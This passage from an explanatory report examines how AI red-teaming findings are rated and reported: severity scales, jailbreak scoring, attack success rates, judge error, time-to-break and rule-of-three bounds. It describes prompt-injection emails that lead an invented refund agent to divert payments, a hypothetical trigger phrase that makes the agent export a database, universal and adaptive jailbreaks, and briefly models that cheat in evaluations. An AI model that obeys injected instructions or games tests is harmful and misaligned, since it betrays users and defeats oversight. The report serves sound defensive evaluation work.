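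Disagreement may be smaller in practice than in the study, because an engineer with access to the system has more information than someone answering an online survey. The study also used version 3.1. But the flaws it asked people to score were familiar ones that security staff see every week. There is much less shared experience with language models, so disagreement about their flaws may be larger. The three scores for the diverted refunds, 6.3, 6.9 and 8.7, all came from defensible readings of the same event.

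The retailer can deal with this with little effort. Two people rate each finding independently, and the report includes both vectors with a one-line reason for each disputed metric. The manager would then see that the difference between medium and high depends on whether diverting a customer's refund is a serious loss of integrity. She is better placed to decide that than the testers because it is a question about the business. Her judgement would also be a better basis for the decision than a rule that blocks a launch at 7.0 and allows it at 6.9.

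### Severity scales for AI systems

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to account for features of AI agents. In version 0.5, from 2025, the rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features, including how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use, whether it remembers past sessions and how predictable it is. These points add up to a score out of 10. The formula averages this score with the CVSS base score, then adjusts the result for known exploitation.

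The invented refund agent might get 1 point each for independence, tool use and unpredictability, and half a point each for planning, use of context and opacity, for a total of 4.5. Averaging that with the CVSS score of 6.9 gives an AIVSS score of 5.7. This is lower than the CVSS score, even though AIVSS adds the second score because agents can make flaws more dangerous. The formula still ranks this agent above a simpler program with the same flaw, but a company can't apply its existing CVSS cut-off to AIVSS scores.

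Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws sorts them by type, such as manipulating a model's answers, tampering with the model itself or extracting private information from it, and assigns a level on the company's usual scale without using a formula. For a manipulated answer, the level depends largely on what the product does with it. Hidden instructions that cause an agent to send out a user's data are more severe than instructions that only spoil a summary, and more severe still if the victim doesn't have to click on anything. By that standard, both of the invented retailer's findings are serious, because the agent acts on its own and the victims are other customers.

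A scale for agents can also grade the actions they take. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes one that starts at L0, for episodes without any consequential action, and goes up to at least L6. In its test without defences, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed at L0 in every episode, while episodes with the older GPT-4o mini ranged from L3 to L6. The test used a single suite and one family of attacks, and few episodes were severe, so it is weak evidence about which models are safe. It gives better support for grading actions, because a pass-or-fail count would have treated L3 and L6 episodes the same.

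When an attacker asks a model for help, both the request and the reply matter. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, scores the two separately. Graders judge the request before reading the reply, because a harmless or dangerous reply would otherwise change how malicious the request looks. They then judge the reply by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

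The two scores together give a priority of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for its answer to count as a failure. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for it to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester. Because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, graders also score the conversation as a whole, and they treat partial answers that add up to a working tool as if the model had supplied the tool.

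*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also uses two scales, but applies both to the response. "Legitimization" is roughly whether the model lends support to a harmful aim, and "enablement" is roughly whether it helps someone achieve it. The benchmark covers eight openly available systems and eleven categories of hazard, and it tests each harmful request with and without the attack to show how much the jailbreak added. A group of language models, calibrated against human annotations, grades the responses. The benchmark covers only single-message attacks, so it does not test the tasks split across several messages that worry Oathout and colleagues.

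Machines can label thousands of findings by severity. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, built an agent that chooses attacks, runs them, labels each finding by severity and maps it to compliance frameworks. In a trial against Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded. The worst finding scored 1.0, or "critical", after the attack led the model to play an invented safety researcher. The selected findings range from a program for loading malicious code to instructions for self-harm, and it is hard to see what a single scale from 0 to 1 could mean across them.

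Automated labels help a person decide which findings in a large pile to review first. They are weak grounds for a launch decision, because much of what makes a finding severe lies outside the conversation. An automated grader can detect from the invented agent's log that the agent ordered a payment to a stranger, but it can't account for the $200 limit, the clerk, or the bank's willingness to reverse the payment unless someone supplies that information. As with the grading of attempts, the report should state who or what assigned each label and whether anyone checked it.

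### Rating a jailbreak

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when a company and a government have no agreed way to establish how severe a jailbreak is. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that within days of the launch of Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic closed it to the public entirely.

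When Anthropic announced at the end of June that it would restore access, it also proposed a common severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. Anthropic then published an early draft for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

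The first of the draft's four axes is capability gain, which measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 whatever the other axes show. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds nothing. Unreliable output also lowers the gain. If only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

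This comparison with other sources is necessary, but developers could abuse it. Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse, and Oathout and colleagues report that the most permissive, an openly available model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. A developer could point to the open model and rate many jailbreaks of its own product as harmless. Sometimes that would be correct, but a weaker model's answer may be worse, and if every developer cites the others, nobody has to fix anything. A report that gives a low rating for this reason should name the alternative source and show that it provides comparable help.

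Breadth is the number of different tasks, targets or types of attack the technique works on. A trick that exposes a single flaw scores zero for breadth. A universal jailbreak scores high, partly because a real attack takes several steps and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Anthropic separates the skill of getting a model to cooperate from hacking skill, which falls under capability gain. A jailbreak that requires an expert in prompting might produce code that a novice can run, while one that a child could copy might produce nothing a professional would want.

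The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person keeps confidential, gets zero. This creates the same difficulty as the threat metric in CVSS, since a red team's findings are confidential by design and a leak or a lucky user could suddenly change the rating. Before a launch, it makes more sense to estimate how long an outsider would take to find the technique than to lower the score because the testers kept it confidential.

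Reproducibility has no separate axis. It affects both capability gain and ease of weaponization, so a reader who sees only those scores could miss that a jailbreak worked once in forty tries. The report should give the number of repetitions and the attack success rate next to the severity rating.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional severity level, which raters may raise but not lower. This floor is a sensible protection against pressure before a launch, when almost everyone involved wants a lower level. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of the jailbreaks he reports to them and decide alone how quickly to respond. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers. A floor doesn't solve the problem he describes, because developers can still dispute the four scores that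 produce it.

Choosing different dimensions can reverse a ranking. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scale of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives a score from 0 to 10 based on a weighted sum of the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects to which the tactic can be adapted (30%) and the average fidelity of the output (30%). In 0DIN's example, a finding that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, at 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

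Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly on one model out of ten, from one vendor out of five, and only for one very dangerous subject. It scores 3.65, with no points for adaptability because it can't be adapted to other subjects. A tactic that works on every model and subject at 40% fidelity scores 8.2. These scores make sense for a programme that wants to warn the whole industry about common weaknesses, but they would badly mislead a developer that has to decide about the one affected model. Breadth across vendors can even lower a finding's severity on Anthropic's scale, since an attacker who can get the same help from five companies gains less from a sixth.

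OpenAI wrote on September 1, 2026, that it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, an industry body, and these criteria closely match Anthropic's draft, so the proposal probably combines the two efforts. Until developers adopt it and outsiders compare how different raters apply it, one company may rate a jailbreak "high" when another would rate it "medium".

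### From ratings to a decision

The simplest rule is that one sufficiently severe finding blocks the launch. The payment-card industry has used such a rule for years. Companies that take card payments need regular scans of their internet-facing systems by an approved vendor, and a flaw with a CVSS base score of 4.0 or more generally fails the scan. The rule is crude, but everyone knows it in advance, and good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure.

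A blocking rule doesn't need a score. The manager at the invented retailer could decide before the test that any finding that lets an outsider see another customer's details will block the launch until a repair passes a retest. Under that rule, the disclosure finding stops the launch and the diverted refunds may not, although both scored 6.9. The rule also leaves less to argue about, since the testers only have to establish whether the details reached them. She has to write it before the results come in, because if she writes it afterwards, with the launch two weeks away, she'll be tempted to word it so that even the worst finding doesn't block the launch.

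For less severe findings, an organisation can limit the number allowed, for example to three medium ones. Many medium findings may mean that the design is poor and more flaws remain. But the count depends on how the testers divide their results. If five emails exploit the same missing check and the team records each as a separate finding, a single flaw exceeds the limit. A team that stops early also finds less, so weak testing makes the limit easier to meet. The limit is useful only if the report also states the attacker budget and groups the findings by cause.

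Chains of minor findings are the easiest to miss, because each finding looks acceptable on its own. Suppose the invented agent also recites its system prompt when a customer asks. If the successful emails depended on the prompt's wording, this leak makes sensitive knowledge public and lowers the attack potential needed to divert a refund from 12 points to 5. The disclosure finding could add to the risk by revealing which customers are waiting for a refund. Many teams would still rate the prompt leak low, and they would have some reason to, since Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a cyber risk.

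CVSS allows raters to score a chain of flaws as if it were one flaw. Take a remote flaw that needs no account and does slight damage, scored 6.9, and a local flaw that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine, scored 8.5. An attacker who uses the first to reach the second gets complete control from anywhere on the internet, and the combination scores 9.3. Anthropic's draft lists links with other open findings as a reason to raise a rating. Other reasons include an output severe enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, and a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon.

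Working out how to chain small flaws together used to take a skilled person some time, which protected systems that had many of them. That protection is weaker now. In tests before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that the model could discover several flaws in a well-defended operating system and combine them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The red team should therefore try its minor findings in combination, and the report should list the combinations it tried. Ten findings make only 45 pairs, and an experienced tester can dismiss most of them at a glance.

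Averaging scores can hide a severe finding. If a team reports one finding with a score of 9.3 and nine with a score of 2.0, the average is 2.7, which is in the low band. Finding more trivial flaws would lower the average further without making the system any safer. The two flaws in the chain above average 7.7, well below the 9.3 for the attack they make possible. Averaging also requires equal steps between scores, which CVSS doesn't have, as Spring and colleagues argued.

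Pooling results has a similar effect. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, GPT-4o mini was the only one of four models that failed, so a single rate for all four would have understated its failures and implied that the other three had some. The same study tested a defence that got a perfect score when episodes were marked only as success or failure. On the severity scale, one episode, or 2% of the total, still reached L4, because the agent did the damage through a different channel. An average severity would have hidden that episode almost as well as the pass-or-fail score did. A count of findings at each level, with a full description of the worst one, would have shown it to whoever had to approve the system.

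## What an attack success rate measures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an attack success rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the testers chose their cases. Changing any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. The manager at the invented retailer may overlook this and take the 4% success rate for diverted refunds as a property of the agent.

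### What to report with the rate

A report should give the goal, attackers, budget, safeguards and judge right next to the rate, along with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For the diverted refunds, this fits into two sentences:

> In 12 of 300 attempts, or 4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 7%), the agent ordered a payment to an account that wasn't the customer's, according to the payment log. The testers could read the system prompt and spent 160 hours on this goal. The agent worked without clerk approval or an email filter.

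The interval accounts only for chance variation from a limited number of attempts, not for cleverer attackers or a different system prompt. It also assumes that the attempts were independent. If the testers wrote 20 basic emails and sent 15 variants of each, they learned less than they would have from 300 unrelated emails, and the correct interval is wider.

Even the wording of the testers' instructions can change the rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five openly available models. Success rates tended to be higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined harm explicitly. They were also higher when the instructions named a broad area of risk or one very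 specific harm than when they named something in between. A model made the attacks, so people may respond to the instructions differently, but the result is a good reason to print the instructions in an annex.

The name "attack success rate" can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, notes that most studies measure the share of goals attackers reached, often after many attempts at each. By that measure, the refund agent's rate would be 67%, because the testers reached two of their three goals. Both figures are correct, and a report has to specify which one it gives.

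### The chance over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually write again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the refund diversion, p is 0.04. The chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.96^25, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 98%. The uncertainty also grows, from an interval of 2% to 7% for one attempt to an interval of 40% to 84% for 25.

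These figures assume that the risk is the same for every customer's account and order. But suppose the agent skips its account check only for orders paid with a gift card, which make up 4% of all orders. It then obeys the malicious email every time for those orders and never for the others. The testers would still measure a success rate of about 4%, but sending more emails about the same order wouldn't help an attacker. With one randomly chosen order, he would have a 4% chance of success whether he sent one email, 25 or 25,000, because they would all fail unless the order was paid with a gift card.

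Many patterns in between also produce the same 4%:

| How the risk is spread | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation has a 4% risk | 4% | 64% |
| Half of situations have an 8% risk, the rest none | 4% | 44% |
| One in ten situations has a 40% risk, the rest none | 4% | 10% |
| 4% of situations always fail, the rest never | 4% | 4% |

The last row is reassuring only if the attacker can't change his situation. If he places a new order before each attempt, his chance over 25 attempts goes back up to 64%. Once he works out that the attack works on gift cards, he succeeds every time. But an engineer can fix a missing check for gift cards much more easily than a small risk that is present everywhere.

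The report must therefore describe how the successes are distributed, which the testers can learn by resending emails. A script can send each of the twelve successful emails another 25 times, for various orders, in one night (300 emails in total). If an email works every time for some orders and never for others, the problem lies in a few weak spots. If it works once or twice in 25 tries whichever order it concerns, the risk is small but widespread. The testers should also resend some of the failed emails, since an email with a 4% chance of working will usually fail the first time.

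Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They changed several settings, including temperature, which controls how varied a model's replies are. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. A report that gave only the single-reply rate would not have shown this increase. It happened because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one, and a 5% chance per reply becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 49 replies.

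### GPT-6 Astra's robustness results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes several robustness tests, which count different things:

| Test | Attacks | What the score counts | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks | Fixed prompts written by attacker models | Share of attacks refused | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adjust to the model's answers | No unsafe help in any of n attacks | Better than earlier models |
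| Indirect prompt injection, internal | Automated attacks hidden in outside material | Share of attacks resisted, averaged per query | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan | 1,810 curated attacks | At least one success within 15 attempts | 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol |

For the static test, OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, then collected a fixed set covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. As OpenAI acknowledges, the older models do badly on prompts designed to beat them, so the gap between them and Astra partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A high score on that half is better evidence, because it suggests that Astra learned more than how to recognise the attacks it had trained on.

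In the multi-turn test, attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach. OpenAI scored this test by the worst case. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, so one successful attack in 50 attempts counts as a failure. This score measures directly what the k-attempt calculation estimates by assuming that attempts are independent. It is the most useful of the four scores to a sign-off authority who expects persistent attackers.

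The internal prompt-injection score is an average per query, which can make a system look safer than it is. A score of 99.79% means that about one attack in 480 succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran the external test on a version of Astra with safeguards on. Its attacks tried to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The 8.5% estimate is an average over the harmful behaviours tested, so it could mean a modest risk for each behaviour or near-certain failure for a few. The card also charts the results for one and ten attempts, which helps distinguish these two cases. A rate that barely rises from one attempt to fifteen suggests that a few behaviours account for most of the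 failures.

In the cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI announced before launch, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. This figure is easy to confuse with Gray Swan's 8.5%, which is for prompt injection and allows 15 attempts. OpenAI's announcement gave neither the number of requests nor a confidence interval, so it supports little more than the claim that Astra did much better than Sol on the same set.

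### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run, and testers can repeat it exactly on the next version of a system. But real attackers can study a defence and change their methods to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

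A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt injection defences, but an adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers who tested these defences also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring system.

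A commercial product with the same defences would not necessarily fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, whereas a product usually has several layers. They also gave the attackers a great deal of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They caution that the rates may not be comparable across defences. Still, the study is strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks does little to predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

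By this standard, the Gray Swan test used a fixed set, since its 1,810 attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026. It shows that Astra resists known attacks better than Sol does. Someone who spent a month studying Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The multi-turn jailbreak test comes closer to measuring what such a person could do, though its attackers were automated and OpenAI ran it without production safeguards.

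A stronger attack isn't necessarily a better test. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous and acceptable systems alike, so its result doesn't help distinguish them. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous systems but 10% of the time against acceptable ones is very informative. The retailer could get a rough idea of which kind of procedure its testers use by asking them to attack a system it already has good reason to trust.

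A report should therefore give separate results for fixed and adaptive attacks. For adaptive attacks, it should also state how long the attackers had and how much they learned from each failure. If the testers in the invented example wrote all 300 emails on the first day and sent them without looking at the replies, they ran a fixed test, even though people wrote the attacks.

### Time and cost to break a safeguard

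A success rate depends heavily on how many poor attempts the testers include. Time-to-break avoids this problem by measuring how long an attacker takes to find an attack that works reliably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbroken model's answers must be about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

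AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests related to biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. A success rate would not have shown this progress, because AISI eventually broke both systems and the finished attacks performed similarly. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

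The two times measure slightly different activities, however, because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but if someone publishes the jailbreak, anyone who can copy it, including a novice, may need only minutes.

The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour result doesn't show that safeguards have weakened since the earlier seven-hour result, because the earlier test concerned biology and this one concerned cybersecurity.

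AISI found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, because companies have put more work into defending against biological misuse. The time also varies by provider. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models. A report that gives a single time-to-break for a whole system should specify the type of request, and ideally also give the time for the type that is easiest to jailbreak.

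FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking under the same conditions. A price is easier for a manager to use than a percentage, because she can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain.

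The invented testers spent 160 hours on the refund goal and succeeded twelve times, or about once every 13 hours. Each success earns at most $200, which is poor pay for a skilled criminal. The attack becomes more profitable if he can reuse one reliable email or have a program write the emails. The report should therefore state separately how long the first success took and how long each repetition takes. If the first success took 13 hours and each repetition takes a minute, the average greatly understates the retailer's problem.

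### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers can check diverted refunds against the payment log, so they will rarely misjudge an attempt. Disclosures of customer details are harder to check, because a language model sometimes invents a name and address, and a judge that sees only the reply may count this as a real disclosure. Another language model acting as the judge will regularly make some mistakes of this kind, which bias the measured rate.

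Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term covers real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers false alarms. Rearranging gives the correction:

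α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a language model judges the refund agent's 300 disclosure attempts and counts 28 successes, or 9.3%. The testers then check a sample by hand and find that the judge recognises 90% of real disclosures but also flags 5% of harmless replies. The corrected rate is (0.093 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5%, so roughly half of the 28 counted successes would be false alarms.

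When attacks rarely succeed, the correction depends mainly on the false positive rate, because nearly all the replies are harmless. A false positive rate of 3% gives a corrected success rate of about 7%, while a false positive rate of 7% gives about 3%. The testers therefore need to check a fairly large sample of harmless replies to estimate that rate. With only 28 flagged replies, it makes more sense for a person to read all of them, plus a sample of the rest to look for disclosures the judge missed.

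False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe system has a 22% chance of at least one apparent success in 25 attempts. A high rate over many attempts may be due more to the judge's errors than to the system's behavior.

Comparisons between systems are particularly vulnerable to judge error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more real successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A report should therefore give the judge's false negative and false positive rates for each system, not just its overall accuracy.

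Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. In one study, a judge based on simple rules scored a jailbreak as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT scored it as successful on 64% of requests to Haiku and 36% of requests to Sonnet.

### Comparing rates from different tests

Judge error is one of two main reasons Chouldechova and colleagues distrust most comparisons of attack success rates. The other is that the rates often measure different things. The researchers liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients to the study would not make that comparison fair.

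One of their examples is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 replies and a scoring program picked the most promising one, while the old method generated only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. When the critics sent each original harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, they reached a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. A report that gives a high success rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats repeating the original request.

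The requests themselves may not be harmful. That second study used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules but included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of its ten requests about political activity, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests would score as unsafe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) adds that people in different languages and cultures may judge the same content differently, so even a careful definition of harm may not carry over from one test to another.

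OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own results in the Astra card's section on harmful requests. It says that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones unless the current table repeats them, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. It builds some of these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly and retires tests that recent models pass too easily. A score could therefore fall next year because the test is harder, or rise because the grader is more lenient. Comparing models within one table is safer because OpenAI reruns the older models, but Astra still has an advantage on prompts written to defeat its predecessors.

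If a supplier offers the manager a rival refund agent with an advertised attack success rate of 1%, she shouldn't conclude that it is four times as safe as her current one. The supplier may have sent each email once, used attacks that were already a year old, or counted a success only when money left the bank. Her own testers could attack both agents with the same goals, the same number of hours and the same definition of success, adapting their emails to each agent. If they use an automated judge, they should check its errors on both.

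## What it means when an attack never succeeds

The invented retailer's testers tried 300 times to export the customer database and failed every time. Before the manager concludes that the database is safe, she needs to know how likely these testers were to find a flaw if the agent had one. Their failure is strong evidence that there is no flaw if they would almost certainly have found one, but weak evidence if they would probably have missed it, because then they would probably have failed either way.

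Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose that before the test the manager puts the chance of a flaw at 30%, and that a team like this one finds such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents in the same position, 300 would have a flaw. The testers would find it in 180 of them and miss it in 120. They would also find nothing in the 700 agents without a flaw. That makes 820 clean results, of which 120, or about 15%, hide a flaw. If f is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the chance that the team detects it, the rule is

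chance of a flaw after a clean result = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)].

A team that finds only 20% of such flaws would miss 240 of the 300. If the manager paid for 160 hours of that team's work and the result was clean, the chance of a flaw would fall only from 30% to about 26%.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a clean result, if the team finds 20% of flaws | If it finds 60% | If it finds 95% |
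|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 38% | 7% |

The starting figure is a judgement. The manager might base it on how many of the retailer's earlier systems had a flaw of this kind, while an engineer who knows that a contractor rushed the database connection might choose a higher one. The testers can't settle which figure is right, but they can provide evidence of how likely they were to detect such a flaw if it existed, and each reader can then apply their own starting figure.

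A clean result from a second team would lower the chance of an undetected flaw from 15% to about 6%, provided the second team is as good as the first and doesn't tend to miss the same flaws. Two teams that took the same training course probably miss the same flaws, so the second result would lower the chance by much less.

### The rule of three

A clean result also limits how high the attack success rate can plausibly be. Independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

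(1 − p)^300 = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so 300p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 1%. The same steps for n attempts give an upper bound of 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 300 failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes, and an attacker needs only one to get the database. To lower this upper bound to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 attempts without a success, which would take 1,600 hours at its current pace. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the count alone can't show that.

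The upper bound on the attack's success rate is higher if the attempts resemble one another. If they are variants of 20 basic emails, and all variants of an email succeed or fail together, the bound is about 14%. Missed successes also raise the bound. If the judge detects only half of the real successes, it doubles from 1% to 2%. AISI faced this problem when it used an automated monitor to look for models that cheat in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it misses, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

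The rule also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what the system will face later. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains the rule to doctors. If none of 300 patients reacts badly to a drug, later patients will probably do about as well, because they are similar people. For the refund agent, the rule assumes that future emails will resemble the testers'. That may be roughly true of opportunists who copy a trick from a forum, but a deliberate attacker looks for emails that work and then sends only those.

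Suppose the agent exports the database whenever an email contains a certain phrase from its supplier's maintenance manual, and no tester has read the manual. The 1% bound is correct for emails like the testers', which have a true success rate of zero, but an attacker who has read the manual succeeds on the first try. A report should therefore say that the bound applies only to emails like the ones the team sent, and explain how the team chose them.

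### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. A common target for the most critical systems on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to support a claim that a system meets that target. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, for a similar target, testing 10,000 copies of a system side by side would still take more than a century.

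Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Engineers can extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as they fix faults, but for such extreme targets this still takes far too much testing. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote one that fails. The reliability estimate then depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that by experiment would take about as long as the test this method was supposed to replace.

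*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing is only about 50%. Under a similar starting assumption, the invented retailer's database has about a 50% chance of surviving another 300 attempts. An assessor who wants to be much more confident needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that neither good development methods nor experience with similar programs was strong enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

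Critics can fairly reply that, for accidents and careless users, most products don't need such a low failure rate. If the retailer could tolerate one success in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 failed attempts would support the claim, and a script could make them. This argument doesn't hold for an attacker who chooses his emails. Aviation regulators look at how developers specified, wrote and checked the software instead of asking for a measured failure rate.

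The most useful reply for a red team is in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), which Strigini himself wrote with Andrey Povyakalo. The paper considers the chance that a program has no relevant fault. If that chance is 85%, as it is for the database after a clean test by the better team, there is at least an 85% chance that the database will survive any number of attempts. The retailer can raise that figure without sending another test email. If its engineers remove the agent's permission to read more than one customer record at a time, no email can make the agent export the whole database in one go, and a colleague can check the permission in a few minutes. Nobody can inspect the language model itself in the same way and confirm that it will never follow a hidden instruction.

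### GPT-6 Astra and the planted targets

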